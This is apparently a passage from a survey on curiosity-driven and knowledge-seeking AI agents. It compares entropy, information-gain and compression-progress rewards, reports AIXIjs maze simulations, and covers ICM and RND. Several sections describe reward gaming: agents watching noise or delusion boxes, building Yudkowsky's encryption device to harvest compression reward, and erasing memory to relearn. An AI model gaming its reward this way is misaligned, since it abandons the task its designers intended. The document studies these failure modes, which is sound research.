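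Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA are entropy-seeking agents named after their average utilities. For Shannon-KSA, this is the Shannon entropy of the next observation. For Square-KSA, it is minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next observations. Both agents use only P(o), the probability of an observation, which combines the agent's uncertainty about the world with the world's own randomness. They therefore cannot tell whether an observation was improbable because they had something to learn or because of chance.

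Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA behave much alike when observations are fairly probable, but they value rare observations very differently. Shannon-KSA assigns about 20 bits to an observation with a probability of one in a million, and this value grows without limit as the probability falls. Square-KSA assigns the same observation a value of −0.000001, just below its maximum of 0.

KL-KSA is the information-seeking agent. Its name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

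### Why known noise is worth nothing

Before it acts, KL-KSA has to estimate how much information each action will bring. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, derives a formula for this estimate. It starts from the average fall in entropy over all possible observations:

E[gain] = Σₒ P(o) · [Ent(w) − Ent(w′)]

Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each hypothesis:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ Pᵢ(o) / P(o)

Multiplying both sides by P(o) shows that P(o) · wᵢ′ equals wᵢ Pᵢ(o). Writing out the two entropies and substituting this product gives

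E[gain] = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log₂(wᵢ′ / wᵢ)

This step assumes that the probabilities within each hypothesis add up to 1. By Bayes' rule again, wᵢ′ / wᵢ is the same as Pᵢ(o) / P(o), so

E[gain] = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log₂(Pᵢ(o) / P(o)) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ ‖ P)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between hypothesis i and the mixture. It is zero if the two give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The expected information gain is the average of these divergences, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each hypothesis.

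Suppose the next observation is pure noise and the agent already knows its distribution. Every hypothesis with nonzero weight then assigns the same probabilities, so Pᵢ(o) = P(o) for all of them. Each fraction in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the expected gain is zero, however improbable the individual observations are. An action has a positive expected gain only if at least two of the remaining hypotheses assign different probabilities to its outcomes.

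### A box that produces random symbols

Now suppose the delusion box can show one of 256 symbols at each step, chosen uniformly at random. Ring and Orseau's box programs are deterministic, so they could not do this alone, but they could come close if the inner environment supplied some noise. For example, a program could add up the pixel values of a flickering camera image and show the last eight binary digits of the total.

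This is the random box that Hibbard warned about. Like the screen with 256 images, it gives Shannon-KSA 8 bits a step. No distribution over 256 symbols has higher entropy, so observing the real world could at most equal the box, and only if the agent considered all 256 symbols equally likely. If the real world is deterministic, the agent will learn to predict it and will then choose the box, where it sees random symbols and nothing of the world. Square-KSA has the same incentive, because equal probabilities also give it the highest possible average utility.

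KL-KSA expects nothing from the box once it knows how the box works. Using it also has a cost, because the agent could have spent the step looking at the inner environment. The table compares the average utility of four kinds of observation:

| What the agent observes | Shannon-KSA | Square-KSA | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture it can predict with certainty | 0 bits | −1 | 0 bits |
| The answer to a question about the world, with two equally likely answers | 1 bit | −0.5 | 1 bit |
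| A random box known to use all 256 symbols | 8 bits | −0.004 | 0 bits |
| A random box that uses either all 256 symbols or only the first 128, with equal probability | 7.8 bits | −0.005 | 0.3 bits |

In the second row there is no noise, and Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA agree. In the last row KL-KSA has a reason to try the box, because it does not yet know whether the box uses all the symbols. But it can expect to gain at most 1 bit in total from answering this yes-or-no question. If Shannon-KSA discovers that the box uses all the symbols, its reward rises from 7.8 to 8 bits a step, so it has more reason to watch the box even though it has nothing left to learn from it.

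KL-KSA's protection depends on its hypotheses as well as its utility function. Suppose its hypotheses were all deterministic, one for each possible sequence of symbols, and all equally likely. Each new symbol would then rule out 255 of every 256 remaining hypotheses. The agent would gain 8 bits of information at every step and would be just as attracted to the box as Shannon-KSA. It ignores noise only if its hypotheses include the possibility that the symbols are random.

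### What Orseau and colleagues proved

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presented the first version of the agent as fully autonomous. AIXI needs a teacher to define its rewards, but the knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore its world as well as possible. Agents usually have to give up some reward to explore, but for this agent exploring and collecting reward are the same.

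Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set how far ahead it plans. This means that the value of its behavior converges, with probability 1, to the best value it could achieve. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent have this property in all deterministic computable environments. Value here means the agent's own utility, so an entropy-seeking agent in a noisy world could do very well by this standard while watching static.

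The 2013 paper covers any countable set of hypotheses, with any prior weights. Its main case is the set of all stochastic computable environments, which are worlds that may involve chance, with probabilities that a program can calculate. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally learns only how well its own policy will do. KL-KSA learns more because an untried action has a positive expected information gain as long as the agent's hypotheses disagree about what the action would do.

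KL-KSA may still never become certain which hypothesis is true. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and an agent that considers every computable world will always have such hypotheses left.

The proofs require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. If the hypotheses include every computable environment, this means assuming that the world is computable. An agent that could run on a real computer would have far fewer hypotheses, and the example with deterministic hypotheses shows what can go wrong if none of them is true.

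The proofs also assume unlimited computation. Leike and Hutter studied how incomputable these agents are when they plan a finite number of steps ahead. They found that a program can approximate the best policy as closely as desired, in that its answers eventually settle on one that is good enough. But this may take arbitrarily long, and an observer can't tell when the answer is final. For exactly optimal policies they could prove only a weaker result, which places the problem one level higher in the standard ranking of incomputable problems.

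An entropy-seeking agent can fail to seek knowledge even in a world without noise. This happens when the agent's probabilities for its next observation add up to less than 1, where the remainder is the probability that the environment ends.

In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent has two equally likely hypotheses and a choice of two actions, α and β:

| | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | Shows 0 with probability 0.1 | Shows 0 with probability 0.5 |
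| Second hypothesis | Shows 1 with probability 0.1 | Shows 0 with probability 0.5 |

In all other cases the environment ends and the agent observes nothing. Only α can help the agent tell the hypotheses apart. But under α, the mixture gives each of the two observations a probability of only 0.05, so the agent's expected utility is

−2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.432

For β the mixture gives the single possible observation a probability of 0.5, so the expected utility is

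−0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5

The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing. Any observation after β must be 0, so the apparent surprise comes entirely from the chance that the environment would end.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem, since α then scores 1 bit and β scores 0. The information-gain formula ranks the actions correctly in this example even without rescaling, giving 0.1 bits for α and 0 for β. Leike and Hutter recommend the rescaled version, which predicts just as well and is no harder to approximate.

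### Traps and destruction

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau explained that if seeking knowledge meant learning to predict every possible future, an agent might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. It would then predict perfectly, much like the prediction-seeking agent that sets its box to show the same picture forever. KL-KSA gives no value to such a jump because there is nothing to learn inside the trap.

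Other results suggest that thorough exploration is dangerous. Aslanides notes that in an uncertain world with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. An agent that stopped trying some action for good would do badly in a world where that action later became the most rewarding. An agent guaranteed to approach the best possible reward in every computable world must therefore keep trying actions, and one of them may eventually be fatal. In the strongest version of this result, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, under an assumption about the true environment.

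These two claims are compatible because they are about different goals. The agent in the destruction result must eventually earn as much outside reward as possible in every world. KL-KSA does not have to do this. It takes a risk only if it expects to learn more by doing so, and if it were trapped, it would lose everything it could have learned elsewhere.

Suppose KL-KSA finds a lever that it thinks has a 50% chance of shutting it in an empty cell forever and otherwise does nothing. Pulling the lever would give the agent 1 bit of information by revealing what it does, and exploring the rest of the world would give it another 10 bits. If the agent pulls the lever first, it expects to gain 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits, compared with 10 + 1 = 11 bits if it explores first and pulls the lever last. With enough time, it will therefore leave the lever until the end.

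But the agent has a reason to pull the lever eventually, because once it has learned everything else, it gives up no other learning by pulling it and still has 1 bit to gain. It would ignore the lever completely only if it were already certain what the lever did. And if it didn't suspect that the lever was dangerous, it might pull it at once. Whether KL-KSA avoids traps therefore depends on whether it recognises them in advance and has enough left to learn elsewhere.

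The word "trap" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A place that gives an agent terrible rewards but always has something new to observe is not a trap for KL-KSA, so a designer could not rely on this result to protect the agent's hardware or people nearby.

Asymptotic optimality does not ensure that an agent avoids traps either. It compares the agent's behavior with the best it could do from its present situation. In a trap, all actions are equally bad, so a trapped agent can still count as optimal.

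The danger returns if a designer uses KL-KSA to explore for a reward-seeking agent, as in the algorithm BayesExp. BayesExp normally pursues reward as AIXI does, but whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, it behaves like KL-KSA for a while. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp never permanently stops exploring. This makes it asymptotically optimal in a weaker sense that allows for occasional exploration, but also exposes it to the risk that comes with such guarantees.

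An agent that avoids every suspected trap has the opposite problem. In a simulation by Aslanides, a reward-seeking agent started with a strong belief that the neighbouring squares were traps, where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It lost only 1 point a step by staying where it was, so it sat in its corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps. One possible compromise is to have the agent learn from a mentor who knows which actions are safe. The agent can then approach the mentor's performance without testing every danger itself, though it isn't guaranteed to do as well as possible.

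### Simulations in a small maze

Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments in 2013 and reported that KL-KSA behaved as expected. The first comparison of all three agents came from AIXIjs, a program by Aslanides that runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser.

The standard world in AIXIjs is a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. One square contains a dispenser, which gives the agent 100 points with 75% probability at each step it spends there. Since the agents cannot plan perfectly, they simulate 600 possible futures before each move and look only six steps ahead. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps, always in the same maze, and recorded the percentage of reachable squares it visited.

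In one experiment, Aslanides put a noise tile next to the agents' starting position. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything else the agents expected to find. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally.

This agrees with the theory. The proofs describe behavior in the limit of unlimited time, while here the difference appeared within 200 steps, in agents with very limited foresight. But Aslanides designed the tile to trap the entropy-seeking agents and put it where they would find it immediately, so the experiment does not show how often such agents would come across an equally attractive source of noise in an ordinary world.

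Watching the tile did not change KL-KSA's beliefs, so its hypotheses must already have agreed about the noise, an advantage that real agents may lack. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent ignores noise that it knows to be noise, but not whether it can discover that an unfamiliar signal is random, or how much time it would waste before it did.

Aslanides also compared the agents without the noise tile, using two sets of hypotheses. In the known-maze model, the agent knows the layout and is unsure only which of the 100 squares contains the dispenser. In the independent-squares model, it also has to learn where the walls are, and it has separate beliefs about each square, so finding one dispenser does not rule out others. The scores below are averages after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs:

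| Agent | Independent squares | Known maze |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8% ± 0.9 | 77.2% ± 20.6 |
| Square-KSA | 86.9% ± 7.8 | 66.2% ± 27.4 |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7% ± 10.0 | 65.9% ± 29.6 |

KL-KSA did best with both models, but for different reasons. In the known maze, the agent only has to learn the dispenser's location. With 100 equally likely squares, this is log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of information, and the agent has all of it after the first payout. From then on, every action has an expected information gain of zero. KL-KSA chooses at random between equally good actions, so it wanders around the maze.

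After the entropy-seeking agents find the dispenser, they can predict everything in the maze except whether the next payout will come. The 75% chance of a payout carries 0.81 bits of expected surprise at every step, so they stay at the dispenser for the rest of the run. This source of noise was part of the task, not something added to trap them.

KL-KSA's higher score in the known maze is therefore not good evidence that it explores better. According to Aslanides, at least part of the difference comes from its random wandering after it has finished learning. The 11-point gap between KL-KSA and Square-KSA is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 5 points at 50 runs per agent. The scores vary so much because one agent may find the dispenser early and stop its deliberate exploration, while another may search most of the maze before finding it.

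The results with independent squares are much clearer. KL-KSA visited more than 90% of the maze in its first 100 steps, and its lead of 12 points over Square-KSA is about eleven times the standard error. It kept exploring after finding the dispenser because it still had something to learn about every other square. Aslanides and colleagues show a run in which it found the dispenser early, continued exploring, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

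With this model, after v visits to an empty square, KL-KSA believes with probability (v + 1)/(v + 2) that the square is empty. This probability is 90% after eight visits and 99% after 98, but it never reaches 100%, so the agent can keep gaining a little information from squares it has already visited, though less with each visit.

Part of the gap between KL-KSA and Shannon-KSA comes from the planning method rather than from noise. The method needs the highest and lowest utilities an agent might receive to put utilities on a common scale. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily. If the limit is too low, the agent may chase extremely improbable observations. If it is too high, the agent's real preferences become too small on the common scale to guide its search. Aslanides attributes Square-KSA's 14-point lead over Shannon-KSA to the fact that Square-KSA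 does not have this problem.

Another unexplained result is that both entropy-seeking agents earned more reward in the known maze than an agent trying to maximise reward. The dispenser was the only source of both randomness and reward, so the entropy-seeking agents had an incentive to stay there. But an ideal reward-seeking agent with the same hypotheses should earn at least as much reward as any other. Aslanides more than tripled the number of futures that the reward-seeking agent's planner simulated, which made little difference, and considered a programming error unlikely. Until someone explains this result, small differences between agents in AIXIjs deserve some caution.

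The noise tile is also not a delusion box, because it leaves the agent's sensors intact. AIXIjs has another tile that lets an agent alter its own sensors, but Aslanides demonstrated it with a reward-seeking agent. The claim that KL-KSA would leave a random delusion box alone therefore rests on the mathematics.

Larger simulations of this kind quickly become impractical. A list of every possible 6 by 6 grid made only of walls and empty squares would contain 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, hypotheses. Aslanides calculates that, for agents that list their hypotheses explicitly, the work of planning with information gain can grow with the square of the number of hypotheses. The independent-squares model avoids such a list, but only because Aslanides built in knowledge of how these mazes work. An agent that has to learn from camera images lacks that built-in knowledge, so it must estimate its information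 gain by a method that needs less computation.

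## Thought experiments about agents that build their own sources of surprise

KL-KSA ignores a random box because it can work out in advance everything its hypotheses imply. A real agent has limited computing power, so the result of a long enough calculation can surprise it as much as a throw of dice. Schmidhuber designed the compression-progress reward for agents with such limits. The reward is the number of bits an agent saves by finding a shorter description of its past observations.

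### Compression progress as a theory of curiosity

*Driven by Compression Progress* distinguishes beauty from interest. An observation is beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to store it, and interesting while the number of bits needed is still falling. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen is beautiful because only its deviations from that average need storing. It becomes boring once the observer has found every regularity in it.

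The theory also predicts that listeners will avoid a song they have just heard ten times in a row, because it has no patterns left for them to discover. They should also avoid a song with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, because they can't find its patterns quickly enough.

Schmidhuber explains science and art in the same way. Physicists set up experiments whose results follow laws they do not yet know. Artists combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts described separately. The main difference is that a scientist can write down the new regularity, while someone looking at a painting may enjoy the progress without knowing which memories have become simpler.

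Most of the evidence for this theory is anecdotal, such as Schmidhuber's memory of grinning in the mirror while learning to juggle. He proposed testing it properly by having people try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate their enjoyment as they went. The theory implies that enjoyment should peak when predictions are improving fastest and vanish when they stop improving.

The theory's clearest success is that an agent earns no reward from watching a dark room or white noise. A camera in a dark room produces only zeros, so the agent can store a million bits from it as an instruction to print zeros and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits. A million bits of white noise take a million bits to store, and the agent can't shorten either description any further.

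Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates this with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a generator of white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

The example also shows that the agent can earn reward from shapes that have nothing to do with the world outside the red boxes. If it had a machine that kept filling red boxes with new shapes, it could stay beside the machine forever and keep earning reward.

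### The encryption device

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, raised a stronger version of this problem after Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In a 2016 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he recalled agreeing that science helps an agent compress its observations, but arguing that the agent would do far better by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of bits and later reveals the key.

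Suppose the device picks a random 128-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million zeros and shows the agent the result. With a good cipher, the result looks like a million coin flips, so the agent's compressor has to store every bit. Then the device reveals the key. The old compressor needs about 1,000,128 bits for the stream and the key together. The new one needs only the key (128 bits) and the number of zeros (20 bits), so the reward is

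r = 1,000,128 − 148 = 999,980 bits

This leaves out the cipher program, which might take a few thousand bits. The agent has to store it only once, however many keys it sees.

Yudkowsky called the device the maximum of Schmidhuber's utility function, and this is very nearly true. Each new observation adds to the number of bits the agent has to store, and each reward is a reduction in that number. Over a lifetime, therefore,

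total reward = bits needed for each observation on arrival − bits needed for everything at the end

where the first term is a sum over all observations. If the compressor never does worse than storing the raw data, the total cannot exceed the number of raw bits received. The device achieves 99.985% of this limit. Physics does much worse, because an agent that knows Newton's law can already compress the next falling apple when it sees it. The device avoids this by choosing a new key each time.

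Any pseudorandom generator could replace the encryption. Such a generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a long stream that a limited observer cannot distinguish from coin flips. The device would print the stream first and the seed afterwards.

An ideal compressor with unlimited time would gain nothing from the device. It could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, find the one that turns the stream into zeros, and store the stream in about 148 bits from the start. A computer testing 10 trillion keys a second would need about a billion billion years to try them all.

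| What the agent observes | Bits needed before | Bits needed after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Encrypted zeros and key, limited compressor | 1,000,128 | 148 | 999,980 |
| Encrypted zeros and key, ideal compressor | 148 | 148 | 0 |

The last row does not rescue the theory, because an ideal compressor never improves and so would get no reward for discovering Newton's law either. Compression progress is possible only because computing power is limited, and that same limit makes the device work.

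Another version of Schmidhuber's reward treats halving a program's running time as equivalent to saving one bit. This hardly affects the device, because decrypting the stream is fast and the device does the slow part, finding the key, for the agent. If decrypting took eight times as long as copying the raw bits, the agent would lose only 3 bits of reward.

The thought experiment shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but not that a particular agent would discover it. An agent that learns by trial and error might never build such a device. For Yudkowsky (2011), the example illustrates the general danger that designers think of the ways to earn a reward that they would like to see, while a capable agent searches a larger set of options. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, he argued against simple designs for safe AI in general and recommended that AI systems learn human values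 in detail.

### Whether the builder deserves credit

Under Schmidhuber's formula, the agent earns a reward for discovering a million zeros even though it put them there itself. Knowing the message does not tell the agent what the encrypted stream will look like. Until the key appears, the agent must store all of the stream to reproduce it, so by the formula's measure the key really does save storage.

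The answer changes if the agent chooses the key. In Schmidhuber's formulation, the history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the key is already in the history when the stream arrives. A compressor with a model of the device can immediately store the stream in about 20 extra bits. The agent might earn a reward once, for learning how the key and the stream are related, but nothing after that.

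When the key is random, Schmidhuber's formula and his verbal definition give different results. Under the definition, data are truly novel only if they contain regularities that the observer does not yet know. By the tenth stream the agent knows the regularity completely and lacks only the latest key, so the stream should bore it, but the formula still gives it another 999,980 bits.

### Possible defences

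Yudkowsky's account of the exchange does not include a reply from Schmidhuber. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Khan, 2009), a set of notes by an audience member, calls Schmidhuber's talk probably the best of the event but does not mention the exchange.

Parts of Schmidhuber's published work could serve as a defence. In 2010 he wrote that an agent will be discouraged from creating patterns too hard for its predictor to detect. This would deter it from building a device that never revealed the key, but once the key appears, the pattern is easy to detect.

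A better defence is that curiosity was meant to be only one of the agent's goals. *Driven by Compression Progress* presents compression progress as an aid to agents that also receive outside reward, especially when that reward is rare, whereas Yudkowsky described it as Schmidhuber's candidate for the one utility function an AI needs. For an agent with both rewards, the incentive to use the device depends on their relative size. A curiosity reward of a million bits per key could easily outweigh an outside reward of a few points, although a designer could limit the curiosity reward.

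Schmidhuber's later comments also suggest that he was not offering a guarantee of safety. In an email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), he wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed" because people will give them many different goals.

One of his earlier designs, from 1997, does offer some protection. Two modules propose experiments and bet on the results, and the loser gives reward to the winner. Since one module's gain is the other's loss, no device can increase their total reward. If neither module has the key, neither can expect to gain by betting on the encrypted stream. If only one had it, that module could win until the other learned to refuse such bets.

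In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) raised two objections to the theory as an account of human interests. The first, which Looks credits to Rayhawk, is that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to people. For example, few people would enjoy watching the encryption device's random-looking digits turn into zeros for the thousandth time, although the formula rewards the thousandth key as much as the first.

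The second objection concerns hyperbolic discounting, the human tendency to undervalue delayed rewards most steeply over short delays. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. They will take 60 points today over 100 tomorrow, because 100/2 is 50. But if both rewards are ten days further away, they will prefer the 100 points, because 100/12 is more than 60/11. Looks argues that people with such preferences also like rewards structured to keep them from being satisfied too soon, such as a novel published in weekly instalments. This preference often outweighs the desire for compression progress, so even if the theory is right about curiosity, it leaves out part of what people enjoy.

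### Four ways an agent can surprise itself

An agent can surprise itself only if something prevents it from predicting the result of its own action. It may not know how the world works, in which case it can learn from the surprise. But even an agent that knows exactly how its device works can be surprised in four cases: the result is truly random, its predictor does not see the action, its computation is limited, or it forgets.

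Truly random outcomes, like the dice machine's, keep surprising even an ideal agent, but once the agent understands the machine, it makes no further compression progress and gains no more information about it.

The second condition can arise when one part of the agent chooses actions and another predicts observations. Suppose the first part turns a lamp on or off, and the second predicts the lamp's state without knowing the chosen action. If the choices follow no pattern, the predictor will be wrong half the time and receive 1 bit of surprise at every step, even though the agent controls the lamp completely. A learning-progress reward may not prevent this either, because the first part could switch the lamp in a simple rhythm until the predictor had learned it, then start a new rhythm and collect more reward. Showing the predictor the chosen action solves the problem.

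An agent with limited computation can be surprised by a result that follows entirely from what it knows, such as the next thousand digits of π. The encryption device uses this limit to expand 128 truly random bits into a million bits that the agent cannot predict.

Forgetting lets an agent learn the same thing twice. An agent that discovers the four-digit combination of a lock gains log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information. If it then erases its memory and tries the lock again, it can gain another 13.3 bits. Whether this increases its total reward depends on how the designer calculates the reward. If the reward subtracts the 13.3 bits lost by forgetting, the cycle adds nothing. If the reward counts only gains, the agent's total rises by 13.3 bits each cycle.

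Schmidhuber addresses this by having the agent store its entire history and test the old and new compressors on the same data. He argues that storage is becoming cheap enough to make this realistic. But his early programs checked their progress on only part of the history to save time, and a neural network can lose old knowledge as it learns new things.

Designers can therefore address three of the four conditions by choosing a reward that ignores known randomness, showing the predictor every action, and keeping a complete record. They cannot give an agent unlimited computing power, so the encryption device remains a problem.

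### What a shuffled deck teaches

Information gain has a different weakness, which a deck of cards makes visible. There are 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷, possible orders of a deck. If an agent shuffles the cards thoroughly and then looks through them, it learns which order they are in and gains

log₂ 52! ≈ 226 bits

It can shuffle them again and gain another 226 bits. But if it already knows that its shuffles are fair, it learns nothing about shuffling.

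Information gain leaves out any surprise that would remain if the agent knew the truth, so the two results differ because "the truth" can mean two things. If it means the present order of the cards, no surprise would remain, so the gain is 226 − 0 = 226 bits. If it means the rules of shuffling, the agent would still be just as surprised by the cards, so the gain is 226 − 226 = 0 bits.

The second figure can be above zero if the agent is unsure how its shuffling works. Suppose it thinks its shuffles are equally likely to be fair or to always leave the top card in place. It can expect to learn about 0.93 bits about its shuffling from the first shuffle, and no more than 1 bit in total, however many times it shuffles.

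*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) notes that researchers use both kinds of information gain. Some measure what an agent learns about a fixed set of hypotheses, and others measure what it learns about latent variables (hidden quantities such as the order of the cards).

The proofs by Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem because each of their hypotheses describes the behaviour of the whole environment over time. Once KL-KSA is confident that the shuffles are fair, it learns nothing from a new order about which hypothesis is true. But designers cannot always ignore the present state of the world. In Aslanides's maze, for example, the task was to find the dispenser, whose location carried 6.6 bits of information. If an agent's reward included information about the present state, and the agent could move the dispenser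 to a random square without seeing where it went, it could earn those 6.6 bits each time it found the dispenser again.

People generally seem to care more about the rules. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* points out that a video game level still becomes boring after endless repetition if only its colours change slightly. Reordering the same cards is a similar kind of change.

Compression progress handles the deck correctly, since the order takes 226 bits to store both before and after the agent has seen it. The encryption device gives the opposite result:

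| Reward | Deck, each new shuffle | Encrypted zeros, each new key |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the present state | 226 bits | 128 bits |
| Information gain about known rules | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Compression progress, limited compressor | 0 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

Information gain at least limits the reward from the encryption device to the 128 bits in the key. It does not count the million bits that the agent can save by using the key.

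### Interestingness as expected progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber developed their account for systems that generate their own training data, such as a language model that learns from its own output. These systems need a way to identify which data are worth learning from before learning from them, but they can measure compression progress only afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress.

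Their analysis uses Kʳ(x), the length of the shortest program that produces the data x within r steps. Allowing more steps may make a shorter program possible, so Kʳ(x) can drop as r increases. Each drop represents a potential discovery. They prove that the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. Experiments with three simple systems, each capable in principle of any computation, showed the same trends.

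In theory, this measure correctly classifies the encryption device's output as uninteresting. A short program containing the key can produce the encrypted stream quickly, so Kʳ is already low at small values of r and cannot drop much further.

In practice, the agent cannot calculate Kʳ for the stream without finding the key. Kʳ includes the time needed to run the program but not the time needed to discover it. A real agent would have to estimate its future progress from experience. If it had studied an encrypted stream for a long time without success, the result about gaps would suggest giving up. But an agent that had built the device would know the key was coming and correctly expect to save nearly a million bits.

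Herrmann and Schmidhuber also describe the most interesting new data as related to what the system has already stored, so that one helps to compress the other. A key that unlocks a stored stream fits this description. Their account helps a system decide where to look for progress, but a practical agent that followed it would still have a reason to build Yudkowsky's device.

A designer might try to remove that reason by counting only the bits that a discovery saves on observations from outside the device. The encryption key would fail this test. Newton's law would pass, because it applies to planets and tides as well as to the apples in an experiment. But the designer would have to specify where the device ends without also excluding what a physicist learns from a particle accelerator.

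## Trained agents offered a screen of random images

KL-KSA lists its hypotheses and updates a weight for each one, which an agent that learns from camera images cannot do. Researchers who built curious agents with neural networks went back to prediction errors, which a network can compute at every step with little computation. They knew that rewarding errors in predicting raw images would attract an agent to noise, so they changed what the network predicts. Experiments with noisy TVs have mostly tested two of the resulting rewards, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) and random network distillation (RND).

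### The intrinsic curiosity module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict where each leaf will be, so if it were rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, it would keep watching forever. They divide the things that change an agent's observations into those it controls, those it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and those it doesn't control and that can't affect it, such as the leaves. They want the agent to be curious about only the first two kinds.

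ICM uses three networks that learn together:

1. The encoder φ turns each observation s into a list of numbers, the features φ(s).
2. The inverse model receives the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Its errors also train the encoder.
3. The forward model receives the features from before the step and the action, and predicts the features after the step.

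The reward is the forward model's error,

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. The leaves move in the same way whether the agent turns left or right, so they do not help the inverse model. The encoder therefore has no reason to include them in the features, and if it leaves them out, the forward model cannot make errors about them.

The same reasoning applies to the other driver's car, which Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features learned this way may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

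Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a 3D game where the agent had to find a vest at least 270 steps away and received outside reward only for finding it. When they replaced 40% of every image with white noise, the ICM agent still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the task without the noise. But the noise covered the same part of the image whatever the agent did, which is the easiest case for ICM.

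### Random network distillation

RND, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does not require the agent to predict the future at all. A target network with random weights that never change turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation. The reward is the predictor's error,

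r = ‖f̂(oₜ₊₁) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

where f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. The target's numbers mean nothing in themselves. But the predictor makes smaller errors on observations that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has found something new.

As a check, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, which would remove the reward everywhere, but the predictor did not generalise that far with ordinary training.

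"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) avoids the second because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. It avoids the third if the designer chooses a target that the predictor can copy.

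*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) later gave this reward a theoretical basis. It proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected RND error equals the variance in predictions across an ensemble of many separately trained networks. Researchers often use this variance to estimate reducible uncertainty.

Like a visit-count bonus, the RND reward should fade at a television with 256 images, even though the agent never learns which image will come next. If every image is new, the agent keeps seeing images the predictor has not trained on. The uncertainty about each image is reducible, but the reward fades only if training on some random images also reduces the error on others. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate at which the RND reward falls with repeated visits is not well defined,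 because it depends on how the network learns.

RND did help with a milder kind of randomness. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues compared RND with a version whose predictor had to forecast the next frame's features. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. The forecasting agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It scored far lower than the RND agent.

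### A television with a remote control

The best-known test of a noisy TV comes from the *Large-Scale Study*. Burda and colleagues define the reward as the surprise at the next observation's features, −log p(φ(oₜ₊₁) | oₜ, aₜ), where p is the forward model's probability. This is the entropy-type reward, applied to features instead of raw observations. With a perfect model, the average reward for a transition still equals the transition's entropy, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions, much as Shannon-KSA does.

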